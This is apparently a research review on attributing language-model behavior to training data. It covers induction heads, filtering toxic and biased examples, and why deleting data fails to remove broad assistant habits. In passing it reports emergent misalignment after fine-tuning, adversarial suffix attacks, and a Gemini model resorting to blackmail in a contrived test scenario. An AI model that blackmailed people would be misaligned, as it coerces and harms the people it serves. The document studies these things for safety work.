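Accuracy on a set of benchmarks depends on so much of the training data that the effect of a small change is hard to detect. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) studies a narrower target, induction heads. Attention heads let a language model draw information from earlier tokens, and some of them become induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If the text contains "A B" and later another "A", an induction head raises the probability of "B". Induction heads appear fairly suddenly in early pretraining, so one can check whether a change to the data makes them appear earlier or later.

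Chen and colleagues computed influence functions with EK-FAC, using only the parameters of one attention head. Their proxy was how much the head's output favored the correct next token in random sequences that repeat. They evaluated with a different measure, the head's attention to the position it should copy from.

They worked with four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, and scored every training example from the period in which the head forms. For the smallest model, they scored 1,024,000 examples and took the top 100,000. They then retrained the model once with the gradients from those examples discarded, which amounts to deleting them, and once with extra copies inserted. They kept the original random seeds and data order.

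Deletion delayed or weakened the head at all four sizes, and repetition made it form sooner. Deleting or repeating the same number of random examples had little effect. The results also held for heads that attend to the previous token. The effects are presented mainly as curves, so their direction is clearer than their size. In the two larger models, the score dropped at first after repetition. Chen and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign of faster formation, but it was the opposite of the predicted change.

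The top examples were full of repetition, such as XML files with long encoded strings, LaTeX, and a nonsense sequence of the same few letters. To test whether a simple search for repeated text would have worked as well, Chen and colleagues built a control set matched for repeated two- and three-token sequences, source, and entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. The set chosen by influence still had a stronger effect. Few selection experiments use a control this strict, and the result makes it less likely that the scores only measured repetition.

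However, the models with deleted or repeated data eventually reached similar induction scores, so the chosen examples affected when the head formed much more than whether it formed. The head kept developing even when Chen and colleagues discarded a random 95% of the training examples during the critical period. This suggests that deleting the most influential examples may not prevent a model from learning a skill, at least one that so much ordinary text teaches.

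Chen and colleagues inserted between 12,500 and 100,000 high-scoring natural examples into the smallest model's training data, and larger numbers had a stronger effect, roughly as the scores predict. They also had a language model extract about 900 patterns from the top 2,000 examples and write programs to generate similar text. Up to 50,000 examples, this synthetic text worked better than the natural text, but at 100,000 it worked less well, probably because it had become too repetitive. Adding up the scores of individual examples would not predict this effect.

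Synthetic text based on the smallest model's scores raised the induction score by about 0.05 in all four models, for example from 0.508 to 0.558 in the largest. Text based on the largest model's own scores raised its induction score by only 0.013. As in the fine-tuning experiments, a model's own scores were not the best way to choose its training data.

When induction heads formed earlier in training, the models also became better at using earlier text to predict later text. Chen and colleagues call this causal evidence that induction heads produce that ability, but they allow that something else could have caused both changes. The experiment changed the training data rather than the induction heads alone, and repetitive text may well teach a model to use its context through other components too.

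Chen and colleagues also computed scores for OLMo-2 models with one and seven billion parameters, which took 80 and 384 GPU hours. The top-scoring examples contained looser repetition, such as lists of similar phrases and tables of monthly figures. Chen and colleagues did not retrain these models because of the cost, so nobody knows yet whether those examples make induction heads form faster at those sizes.

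## Removing toxic and unsafe data

Developers who want to delete unsafe training examples must first find them. This is a retrieval problem, and anyone with correct labels can check the result without training a model. Checking whether the deletion improves the model's behavior requires retraining. Even when detection is accurate, the model may not become safer, because it may have learned the behavior from other data, such as its pretraining text, and some of the unsafe examples may have had little effect on it.

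### Fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000

The toxicity task in the DATE-LM benchmark is mainly a detection test. Jiao and colleagues took 10,000 ordinary chats and added 66 to 97 unsafe ones from one of three public collections (ToxicChat, XSTest-response or JailbreakBench). In one unsafe example, a user asks how to make people believe the Rwandan genocide never happened, and the response outlines a disinformation campaign. The query set held 10 or 30 other unsafe examples from the same collection. They fine-tuned a model on each mixture and ranked the training examples with each method.

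The detection score is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe examples that are flagged. The curve plots precision against recall as more examples are flagged, starting from the top of the ranking. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a random one scores about 0.01 here because fewer than 1% of the examples are unsafe.

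A second version of the task adds between 66 and 121 safe refusals, which pair a toxic prompt with a response that declines it. Developers include such examples to make models safer, so a good filter should keep them. The table gives averages over the three collections. WildGuard, Llama Guard and OpenAI Moderation are moderation classifiers, which classify text without using information about the model being trained.

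| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.269 | 0.253 |
| Similarity of representations, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| LESS, Pythia-1B | 0.704 | 0.515 |
| EK-FAC, Pythia-1B | 0.571 | 0.313 |

Adding the refusals barely affected the classifiers, but the scores of the other methods fell sharply. The worst case was LESS with Llama-3.1-8B on JailbreakBench, whose score dropped from 0.767 to 0.114. With the two smaller models, LESS had found the JailbreakBench examples perfectly before the refusals were added. Jiao and colleagues think that those examples were easy to find because they are uniform in structure, and that attribution methods respond to style even when the intent is different.

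Ranking refusals near the top is a more serious failure for attribution than missing some of the unsafe examples. Training on a refusal should make an unsafe answer to a similar prompt less likely, so an accurate influence score would probably be negative and place the refusal near the bottom. A developer who deleted the top-ranked examples would remove many that make the model safer.

The choice of queries mattered even more. When Jiao and colleagues replaced the held-out examples with unsafe answers the model had written, LESS's detection score on JailbreakBench fell from 1.000 to 0.002 for Pythia-1B, worse than a random order.

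### Neutral words in the queries

Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, explain that a model's own answers make poor queries because most words in an unsafe answer are harmless, and the gradient of the whole answer sums the contributions of every word. To show this, they used single words from unsafe answers as queries. Common words such as "and" and "the" gave detection scores of 0.07 or less, while "poison", "commit" and "weapon" scored above 0.13.

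Their method, DABUF, uses confirmed unsafe training examples as queries instead. To find them, Llama Guard screens the whole training set, and people check the candidates it flags, which number fewer than 200. DABUF then ranks the training set by the cosine between gradients, computed much as in LESS but from only the last checkpoint. For Llama-3-8B, changing the queries raised the detection score from 0.05 to 0.52 on ToxicChat and from 0.35 to 0.74 on XSTest-response.

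The training sets held about 41,600 ordinary chats, more than 100 safe refusals, and 65 or 97 unsafe examples. Pan and colleagues put the unsafe share below 0.025%, but it is about 0.2% by their counts. DABUF did better on ToxicChat than WildGuard (0.45) and Llama Guard (0.30), but both classifiers beat it on XSTest-response, with 0.86 and 0.83. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' training data, which resemble XSTest-response. The comparison slightly favors DABUF, because it builds on a classifier's output and human labels, while the classifiers get no examples of what to look for. DABUF needs little labeling, though, since 20 confirmed examples were enough to beat the classifiers on ToxicChat.

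These results are hard to reconcile with those in DATE-LM, where LESS with Llama-3.1-8B scored only 0.26 on ToxicChat mixed with refusals, while WildGuard scored 0.55. Both experiments used 30 ToxicChat queries and similar gradients, but they differed in pool size, starting model and training details. Gradient-based detection seems to depend heavily on such choices, though it isn't clear which matters most.

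*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, in the version presented at ICML 2026, introduces Denoised Representation Attribution. This method reduces the contribution of the neutral words to the representations of both the training examples and the unsafe targets, which can be gradients or the model's hidden states. On jailbreak data and gender bias, the paper reports that the method significantly improves attribution methods and outperforms the leading alternatives, most of which are moderation classifiers. If neutral words are the main problem, this approach might also help distinguish refusals from unsafe answers, since the two share a topic but few harmful words.

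### Safety after retraining

Jiao and colleagues tested deletion by removing the 30 highest-ranked examples and retraining, but only for the mixtures without refusals. GPT-4o graded the new models' answers to unsafe prompts from 1 to 5, and the table gives the percentage of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that received a 5, meaning full compliance. GradSafe uses gradients from a separate model to look for unsafe examples.

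| 30 examples removed by | Detection score | ToxicChat | XSTest-response | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 40.7 | 86.0 | 60.0 |
| Similarity of representations | 0.989 | 29.3 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 27.3 | 86.0 | 58.7 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 22.7 | 72.0 | 55.3 |
| GradSafe | 0.546 | 30.7 | 80.0 | 70.0 |
| No unsafe data from the start | – | 32.0 | 62.0 | 56.0 |

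How well a method detected unsafe examples was a poor guide to how safe the model was after filtering. Ranking examples by similarity of representations detected the unsafe ones almost perfectly, but filtering with LESS produced a safer model on all three tests. With the two smaller models included, LESS gave the lowest rate of unsafe answers in all nine comparisons. This would be expected if its scores pick out the unsafe examples that affect the model most, and not just those that look most unsafe.

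However, the LESS results look too good. Removing 30 examples leaves more than half of the unsafe data in place, but models trained on the LESS-filtered data averaged 40.7% unsafe answers, nearly the same as the 40.1% for models trained without any unsafe data. On ToxicChat, Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 9 points lower after filtering with LESS than after training with no unsafe data. Chance probably explains part of these results. Every rate for XSTest-response is a multiple of 2 points, which is consistent with five answers to each of ten prompts. In that case, a change on one prompt could move the rate by 10 points. There was also no comparison with random deletion, although removing 30 random examples out of 10,000 would presumably change little beyond the variation between training runs. That variation may be large, since filtering by similarity of representations raised the rate on JailbreakBench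 by 14 points.

Pan and colleagues removed the top 100 examples and retrained two models. They report the percentage of test prompts that drew an unsafe answer.

| 100 examples removed by | Llama-3-8B, ToxicChat | Llama-3-8B, XSTest-response | Gemma-2-9B, ToxicChat | Gemma-2-9B, XSTest-response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 93.3 | 50 | 90.0 | 100 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 96.7 | 25 | 90.0 | 45 |
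| GradSafe | 93.3 | 25 | 86.7 | 60 |
| Llama Guard | 90.0 | 50 | 90.0 | 30 |
| WildGuard | 90.0 | 15 | 80.0 | 20 |
| DABUF | 86.7 | 5 | 66.7 | 15 |
| Ordinary chats only | 66.7 | 0 | 83.3 | 70 |

DABUF gave the safest filtered model in all four columns, but by small margins in three of them. Its lead over WildGuard was one, two, four and one prompts, with 30 test prompts for ToxicChat and 20 for XSTest-response.

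For Llama-3-8B on XSTest-response, the top 100 examples from Llama Guard and from DABUF each included 57 unsafe ones. Yet the model trained on data filtered with Llama Guard gave unsafe answers to 10 of the 20 prompts, and the model trained on data filtered with DABUF to only 1. Sampling noise in the prompts is unlikely to produce a gap that wide. Either DABUF removed different unsafe examples that mattered more, or the two training runs happened to turn out differently. Repeated runs could show which explanation is right.

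The Gemma results on XSTest-response suggest that something besides the unsafe examples affected safety. OpenAI Moderation caught only 19 of the unsafe examples, but after filtering, unsafe answers fell from 100% to 45%, well below the 70% of the model trained on ordinary chats alone. Removing unsafe data can't by itself make a model safer than one that never saw any. One likely reason is that the filtered sets still contained safe refusals, which the ordinary chats lacked. A better baseline would be a model trained on both the ordinary chats and the refusals.

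### A bias that moderation classifiers do not cover

Moderation classifiers detect a fixed list of harms, which may not include the one a developer cares about. Pan and colleagues tested such a case with 10,000 short biographies, each labeled with the person's occupation. They added 150 biographies of female physicians with the label changed to "nurse". None of these examples is offensive, and the set also contained correctly labeled nurses and physicians of both sexes. The queries were 50 biased answers from the trained model, which were short enough to avoid the problem of neutral words.

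The baseline was a text-embedding model that ranks examples by their similarity to the queries. Its detection score was 0.09, compared with 0.47 for DABUF with Llama-3-8B and 0.53 with Gemma-2-9B. To measure bias after retraining, Pan and colleagues gave the model male and female versions of physicians' biographies. The gender gap is the share of male versions that the model labels as physicians minus the same share for female versions.

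| Training data | Gap, Llama-3-8B | Gap, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the biased examples | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| With the biased examples | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 100 removed by embedding similarity | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| 100 removed by DABUF | 0.14 | 0.02 |

For Gemma, DABUF's filtering removed all the added bias, although only 67 of the 100 deleted examples were biased and 83 biased examples remained. For Llama, it deleted 61 biased examples but removed only a sixth of the added bias. Filtering by embedding similarity deleted 50 biased examples, yet the Llama model became much more biased. Pan and colleagues suggest that this method also deleted useful examples with similar content, such as correctly labeled examples of female physicians. That is plausible, and it would mean that fairly good detection made the model's behavior worse. But without repeated runs or a comparison with random deletion,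 it is hard to tell how much of any of these changes is noise.

### Why deleting toxic documents barely helped

Pretraining text is harder to filter than chat data. A single chat example is often plainly safe or unsafe, but a toxic remark may take up one sentence of a long web page. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) first tried the standard approach. They trained Pythia-160M on one billion tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and computed influence functions with EK-FAC. As queries they used toxic completions from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of sentence openings and their continuations. They then deleted the highest-scoring training examples and retrained the model from scratch.

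To measure toxicity, they had each model continue each prompt 25 times and scored the continuations with Detoxify, a toxicity classifier. The toxic rate is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. They also report the highest score among each prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts.

Deleting up to 10% of the training data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of it lowered toxicity by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at ordinary text. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 21%, and accuracy on LAMBADA fell by 13%. The experiment did not include random deletion of the same amounts, so even the 33% reduction may be partly due to training on less data.

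Coalson and colleagues give two reasons for this failure. High-scoring documents were often full of common tokens, such as punctuation and the word "the", which make any English sentence more likely, toxic or not. And a single score for a whole document can miss a short toxic passage, or cause much harmless text to be deleted along with it.

### Scoring one token at a time

Their method, IF-Guide, contrasts toxic queries with non-toxic ones. Let $\bar g_{\text{tox}}$ be the average gradient of the log-probability of the toxic completions, and $\bar g_{\text{safe}}$ the same average for non-toxic completions. The loss on a document is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so its gradient splits into one part per token. The score of token $j$ in document $i$ is

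$$S_{ij} = -(\bar g_{\text{tox}} - \bar g_{\text{safe}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x_{ij},\theta).$$

A positive score predicts that giving the token more weight would make toxic completions more likely relative to non-toxic ones.

A model with two parameters can illustrate the effect of the subtraction. Suppose the first parameter controls ordinary fluency and the second controls toxicity, and we ignore the curvature, so each score is a dot product. Toxic and non-toxic completions both need fluent English, so their average gradients might be $(10, 2)$ and $(10, 0)$. Suppose also that training on "the" pushes the parameters by $(3, 0)$ and training on an insult pushes them by $(1, 2)$. If we score against the toxic average alone, "the" gets 30 and the insult gets 14. If we first subtract the non-toxic average, which leaves $(0, 2)$, "the" gets 0 and the insult gets 4.

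Taking the top-scoring tokens still did not work well in early tests, so IF-Guide adds further steps:

1. It marks the 1% of tokens with the highest scores.
2. For each document, it counts the marked tokens and adds up their scores. It rescales both numbers to run from 0 to 1 and ranks the document by their harmonic mean, which is high only if both are high. Documents with a single stray high-scoring token therefore rank low.
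3. Going down this ranking, it selects every marked token and one neighbor on each side, and stops when it has selected 2% of all tokens, or 20 million.

The model then trains from scratch with a changed objective. If $T_i$ is the set of selected positions in document $i$, the loss is

$$-\sum_{j \notin T_i} \log p(x_{ij}) + \lambda \sum_{j \in T_i} \log p(x_{ij}),$$

where $p(x_{ij})$ is the probability the model gives to the token after reading the text before it. The first sum is the usual loss on the remaining tokens. The second has the opposite sign, so with $\lambda = 1$ the model learns to make the selected tokens less likely.

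### What the scores and the penalty each contribute

Penalizing a token is a stronger intervention than deleting it. In ordinary training, each token has weight 1. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the selected tokens weight 0, which amounts to deletion, except that the model still uses them as context for later tokens. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives them weight −1. A low toxic rate with the penalty therefore doesn't show that deletion would work as well.

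Coalson and colleagues use Pythia-410M to separate the two contributions. Some of their variants use Detoxify instead of influence scores to choose what to delete or penalize.

| Selected text and treatment | Toxic rate | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary training | 57.5% | 20.8 | 47.6% |
| Chosen by Detoxify, deleted | 33.4% | 20.6 | 46.4% |
| Chosen by Detoxify, penalized | 21.1% | 88.4 | 16.9% |
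| Top tokens by plain influence, penalized | 43.4% | 21.0 | 48.1% |
| Chosen by IF-Guide, deleted | 26.3% | 20.8 | 48.2% |
| Chosen by IF-Guide, penalized | 8.5% | 21.9 | 46.2% |

Deleting the tokens chosen by IF-Guide cut the toxic rate by 31 points, and penalizing them cut it by a further 18. Most of the reduction came from not training on those tokens, which is a good result for the selection method. Deleting them also cut the rate by 7 points more than deletion by Detoxify did, even though Detoxify was the classifier that graded the outputs.

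In that comparison, Detoxify selected whole passages and IF-Guide selected single tokens, so IF-Guide's advantage may come from finer selection instead of influence scores. Penalizing whole passages ruined the model, probably because they consist largely of ordinary words. A closer comparison would have deleted or penalized individual words that a classifier or a list marks as toxic. A random 2% of tokens would also have been a useful control.

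Influence scores also determine only part of what IF-Guide selects. With the penalty but without the neighboring tokens, the toxic rate was about 43%, no better than with plain influence scores. Adding one neighbor on each side lowered the rate to 9%, but adding two gave 45%. Coalson and colleagues explain that one neighbor helps because toxicity spans several words, and that two do worse because the wider window takes in too much harmless text. Both explanations are plausible, but the scores give no reason to expect one neighbor to work so much better than none or two.

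The results also allow a rough check of the linear forecast. Changing a token's weight from 1 to −1 is twice as large a change as deleting it, so it should have twice the effect. The toxic rate fell by 49 points with a weight of −1 and by 31 points with deletion, a ratio of about 1.6. This is closer to 2 than one might expect, since the rate can't fall below zero and isn't the quantity that the scores forecast. The linear forecast failed completely when $\lambda$ exceeded 1. Training became unstable, the models repeated the same tokens endlessly, and the toxic rate rose above 80%.

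### Comparison with other defenses

Coalson and colleagues trained four models from scratch, with between 160 million and one billion parameters. Ordinary training gave toxic rates of 56% to 59%, and IF-Guide reduced them to between 5% and 9%. Deleting passages that contained banned words left them at 39% to 45%. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes a finished model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, left them at 33% to 48%.

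The closest competitor was Reward Augmented Decoding (RAD), in which a second model steers the choice of each word away from toxic language. RAD had a toxic rate of 9% to 14% and did better than IF-Guide on non-toxic prompts. It was again the strongest single defense on two other test sets of almost entirely non-toxic prompts. RAD requires extra computation for every word the model writes, whereas IF-Guide requires none after training. Combining the two lowered the toxic rate to between 2% and 3%.

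Detoxify both labeled the queries and graded the outputs in these experiments, so a model trained with IF-Guide might have learned to avoid whatever Detoxify flags. Coalson and colleagues partly address this with a second classifier, which had no part in the selection and was trained to recognize implicit toxicity, such as stereotypes expressed in polite language. By that measure, IF-Guide reduced the toxic rate of Pythia-1B from 56% to 23%, compared with 28% for RAD and 41% for both DPO and deleting the data Detoxify flagged. The reduction is smaller than for explicit toxicity, where the same model's rate fell from 59% to 6.5%.

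Larger models lost more fluency. Perplexity rose by 4% for Pythia-160M, 19% for Pythia-1B and 29% for Llama-3.2-1B, whose accuracy on LAMBADA also fell by 12%. Coalson and colleagues describe these losses as well within the range reported for other methods. Yet they call a 21% rise in perplexity and a 13% loss of accuracy significant when deleting half the data causes them. They expect the losses to shrink with more training data, since their corpus was about twenty times too small for models of this size, but they did not test this.

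### Scores from other models

Scoring a billion tokens with Llama-3.2-1B would take 145 hours on an H100 GPU. Using Pythia-160M instead, with some technical shortcuts, reduces this to 7.5 hours. Coalson and colleagues used each of their four models to select tokens for the other three. Toxicity rates changed by at most 4.5 points compared with using each model to select its own tokens.

On average, any two models agreed on only 45% of the 20 million selected tokens, though chance would produce just 2%. These different selections still led to similar behavior. Many toxic tokens may be interchangeable, or the penalty may be strong enough that the exact choice matters little. Either way, a developer can use a small scorer, as the fine-tuning experiments also suggested.

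### Preventing toxicity or suppressing it

Coalson and colleagues present IF-Guide as a way to stop models from learning toxic behavior. As evidence, they estimated the probability that each layer of Pythia-1B gave to toxic words, using prompts where the ordinary model's next word was toxic. In the ordinary model, the average probability rose to 0.16 in the last layers. After DPO it was still 0.13, but with IF-Guide it never exceeded 0.004.

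Another of their experiments suggests instead that the model suppresses toxic language it has learned. They computed the average difference between the model's activations on toxic and non-toxic prompts, and added multiples of it to the final layer while the model was writing. In the ordinary model, larger multiples steadily increased toxicity. In the IF-Guide model, adding the difference had no effect, but subtracting it raised the toxic rate to 100%. A model that had never learned toxic language should not produce it so readily. The penalty seems to have taught the model which words to avoid, as one would expect when the objective trains on those words with the opposite sign.

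This suppression made the model harder to attack. Coalson and colleagues searched for prompt suffixes that would make Pythia-410M produce a toxic completion. The attack succeeded for about 40% of 100 prompts with the ordinary and DPO models, and for 22% with the IF-Guide model.

IF-Guide also works on models that have already finished pretraining. Coalson and colleagues fine-tuned six models on up to 800 million more tokens with the same objective, including published versions of Pythia with 2.8 and 12 billion parameters. The average highest toxicity score fell by a factor of 3 to 5.7, about as much as when training from scratch, and perplexity rose by no more than 6.5%. This is probably the most practical use of the method for developers, because 400 million extra tokens were enough for large reductions. But the two larger models had learned their toxic language from the Pile, a different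 corpus that Coalson and colleagues never scored. Deleting tokens from the new data could not have removed what those models had already learned, so their improvement is better evidence that the penalty works than that attribution does.

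## Removing data behind broad assistant behaviors

The source of a chat model's general habits is harder to spot than a toxic remark in a training document. A model may bold key phrases, give both sides of a political dispute, or tell upset users that their feelings are valid, with no obvious group of training examples behind the habit. In July 2026, Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, tested whether attribution methods could find the examples responsible for seven such behaviors. For six, deleting the top-ranked examples worked no better than deleting random ones.

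### A short fine-tuning run

Rosser and Lee used OLMo 3 7B, a model from the research institute Ai2 whose training data are public. They started from the midtrained version, which had been trained on 100 billion tokens concentrated on mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning, but had not yet been fine-tuned. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of Ai2's own fine-tuning set. The sample kept the proportions of the categories but left out examples longer than 8,192 tokens.

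They then looked for behaviors that distinguished the fine-tuned model from the midtrained one, and chose seven:

- using bold text and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- giving politically liberal answers
- giving answers favorable to the Chinese Communist Party
- validating the user's feelings
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

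For each behavior they wrote 100 questions and a rubric, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers.

The short run produced only a rough assistant. The model learned to separate its reasoning from its answer, doing so correctly in 98% of responses, up from 35%. But a judge found that only 49% of its responses were usable answers from an assistant, compared with 14.5% for the midtrained model and 98% for the version Ai2 published. Models that scored lower on the seven behaviors often scored lower on this check too, so a deletion that merely made the model a worse assistant could look like a successful removal of one behavior.

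### Four ways to rank the examples

Rosser and Lee ranked all 25,000 examples for each behavior with EK-FAC influence scores, an LLM judge, a probe and a method based on activations. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored each example from −5 to 5, with instructions to ignore the topic and look for indirect signals such as uncritical compliance, deference and hedging. Those signals have little to do with bold text, so the judge may have been a weak test for that behavior.

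To train the probe, they had a larger OLMo model write answers that strongly showed a behavior and answers that strongly avoided it. A logistic regression learned to separate the two sets by their activations. If $h(x)$ is the average activation over a training example $x$, $\mu$ the average over the training set, and $\hat w$ the direction that the regression found, scaled to unit length, the score is

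$$s_{\text{probe}}(x) = \hat w^{\top}\big(h(x) - \mu\big).$$

The activation method compares the model before and after fine-tuning. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the average activations in the midtrained and fine-tuned models. For $K$ queries $q_k$ that bring out the behavior, the average shift is

$$v = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(h_1(q_k) - h_0(q_k)\big),$$

and a training example's score is the size of its own shift in that direction:

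$$s_{\text{act}}(x) = \frac{v^{\top}}{\lVert v\rVert}\big(h_1(x) - h_0(x)\big).$$

If fine-tuning shifts nearly every text in the same direction, perhaps because the model has become more of an assistant, this score will partly measure that shared shift. Gradients had a similar problem in the long mathematical solutions Lee and colleagues studied, where the same few directions dominated for every target.

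### What happened after deletion

Rosser and Lee deleted the top 10% of each ranking, about 2,500 examples, and then, in a separate round, the top 25%. Each time, they retrained from the midtrained model and compared the result with deleting the same number of examples at random. Refusal was the only behavior that clearly fell further when they chose examples by score, and the probe and the judge worked best for reducing it.

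The phrase "your feelings are valid" gave the most surprising result. Only 50 of the examples (about 0.2%) contain "valid" together with a word such as "feeling" or "concern". A deletion of 2,500 examples could have included all 50, yet the retrained models used the phrase as much as before. Deleting those 50 examples by keyword search would have tested more directly whether explicit examples teach the phrase.

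One retraining run failed to produce an assistant, which made the data removal look successful. The model retrained without the probe's top examples for ethical frameworks cited such frameworks much less, but it also scored like the midtrained model on every other behavior.

For the both-sides behavior, they also deleted progressively larger amounts of data, chosen by the judge's ranking. The behavior became weaker, but deleting each of these amounts at random weakened it just as much. They ran this test for only one behavior and one method because it required so many training runs.

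### A control with known bad data

A ranking can fail because the method is poor or because no small set of examples is responsible. To distinguish these two causes, Rosser and Lee used the positive control described earlier, in which training on risky financial advice causes emergent misalignment. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) traces the term "emergent misalignment" to 2025 work by Betley and colleagues, whose model learned to write insecure code and then also began to advocate harm to humans.

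The judge and the probe passed this test, removing all or nearly all of the misalignment, so a simple mistake in the method probably doesn't explain their failure on the broad behaviors. An influence score should reduce misalignment by more than the number of bad examples it removes would suggest, because it should pick out the ones with the largest effect. But EK-FAC left more misalignment than the activation method did, even though it left a smaller share of bad examples. After deletion by EK-FAC, bad examples made up 29% of the remaining data and 12.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 32% and 6.1% for the activation method. EK-FAC's failure on the seven behaviors is therefore weak evidence about those behaviors.

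Unlike the main experiment, the control also let the methods delete exactly as many examples as there were bad ones, and the judge deleted nearly all of the bad ones. With a deletion budget of 10% or 25%, the same ranking would have left most of the bad data in place.

### Code, refusals and bold text

Rosser and Lee then trained on data that seemed unrelated to the behaviors. They fine-tuned the midtrained model on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. Most of the behaviors still appeared, including the liberal lean and the habit of giving both sides. Bold formatting and validating feelings were less prominent, and refusal did not increase.

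They also tested refusal in the opposite direction by adding to the coding data the 25% of examples that the judge or the probe ranked highest for refusal. The retrained model refused more than the model trained without the top 10%. Deletion reduced refusal and addition restored it, and the two results together are much better evidence of a causal link than either alone.

For bold text, the edit removed the markers that produce bold type but kept the examples. The share of the model's answers that used bold did not fall. This is hard to explain if the model learned the habit by copying bold text. But the edit left in place the headings and lists that usually come with bold, and a model that has seen many formatted answers in midtraining may associate one kind of formatting with the others.

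### Taught or elicited

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach the behaviors through weak signals spread over nearly all the examples, so that deleting a small subset doesn't remove the behaviors. Alternatively, the midtrained model may already be able to play an assistant with these habits, and fine-tuning may only elicit that persona, the character a model adopts in its answers. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a related view, the persona selection model, in which its assistant Claude is something like a character in a story that the AI generates.

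The two explanations lead to different predictions about the midtrained model. If fine-tuning only elicits a behavior, the midtrained model should already show it whenever it acts as an assistant. To test this, Rosser and Lee started the model's reasoning with "Okay," a common opening for it, and counted only usable assistant answers. In another test, they cut off a response by Ai2's published model just before the behavior appeared and had the midtrained model continue it.

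| Behavior | After training on code alone | Gap when the midtrained model acts as an assistant | Continuing a cut-off response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides, ethical frameworks, liberal lean, China-friendly | Present | Closed or much smaller | Already present |
| Bold formatting | Present but weaker | Part of it remains | Already present |
| Validating feelings | Present but weaker | Part of it remains | Taught in fine-tuning |
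| Refusal | No increase | Part of it remains | Taught in fine-tuning |

These results favor elicitation for the four behaviors in the first row. The midtraining data also make elicitation more plausible because they include Tulu 3, a fine-tuning collection from which Ai2 drew part of the later fine-tuning data. Deleting examples from the fine-tuning data therefore leaves their counterparts in the midtraining data.

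Validating feelings is harder to fit into this account. The continuation test suggests that fine-tuning taught this behavior, yet deleting examples did not remove it. This is consistent with the teaching being spread across many examples, but it's also possible that all four methods ranked the examples badly. Refusal also seems to be taught in fine-tuning, but by a concentrated set of examples that a method can find.

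Rosser and Lee also skipped midtraining and fine-tuned the pretrained OLMo for four times as long. This model still showed most of the behaviors. They repeated the deletions for two behaviors, and the deletions worked somewhat better than before, especially the 10% deletion for validating feelings. Training on code alone also reproduced less of the full model's behavior. Midtraining therefore seems to be only part of the reason the behaviors are hard to remove. The pretrained model gave a usable assistant answer only 0.6% of the time, so they could not check directly whether it already had the same behaviors in its assistant persona.

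The success of training on code is also inconclusive, because the responses to coding problems may themselves carry traits of the model that wrote them. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* has evidence for this from another family of models. The related *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, also from Google DeepMind, had attributed most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning combined, so the fine-tuning data was an obvious place to look for their source.

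The researchers studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. It expresses negative emotion when told repeatedly that it is wrong, doubts that the year is 2026, and resorts to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. They fine-tuned its pretrained base model on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data, varying only which model wrote the responses. With responses by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the blackmail and the doubt about the year persisted. With OLMo's original responses, which came from two other models, both traits largely disappeared. Pretraining therefore had not fixed these two traits, since the fine-tuning responses determined whether they appeared. Negative emotion depended more on the prompts than on which model wrote the responses.

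Deletion failed here as well. The responses to 734 prompts mentioned a date. When the researchers dropped these prompts and kept Gemini's responses to the rest, the confusion about dates hardly changed, but it went away when they replaced the responses to those prompts with OLMo's. They found the same result for blackmail with the 540 prompts that led to roleplay. So a behavior can persist after the related prompts are deleted, even when the fine-tuning responses produce it.

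In random mixtures of the two sets of responses, the confusion about dates grew smoothly with the share of Gemini's responses, while a smaller share was enough for blackmail. A smooth increase suggests that many responses each contribute a little. It is also compatible with elicitation, if each response makes the Gemini persona slightly more likely, and Google DeepMind treats it as only mild evidence for that view.

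A third possibility is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text unrelated to that trait, written by another model that shares its starting parameters. Google DeepMind considers it unlikely here because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different parameters.

Attribution by deletion is poorly suited to broad assistant behaviors. Google DeepMind points out that such methods estimate the effect of removing a small amount of data, which works if a few examples are necessary for a behavior. If any sufficiently large subset of the data would produce the behavior, removing a few examples changes nothing, however accurate the influence ranking. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) reported an early case of this, in which no small subset of examples was critical to learning the concepts studied.

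### Activations instead of example answers

Attribution has worked better on narrower targets. One approach is to change the proxy. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, argue that a query made of particular sentences favors training examples with similar wording, even when a developer cares about something more abstract, such as flattery. Their proxy is the strength of a concept inside the model. If $a_\ell(q)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for a query $q$, and $v$ is a direction that represents the concept, the influence function becomes

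$$I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta\big(v^{\top}a_\ell(q)\big)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta).$$

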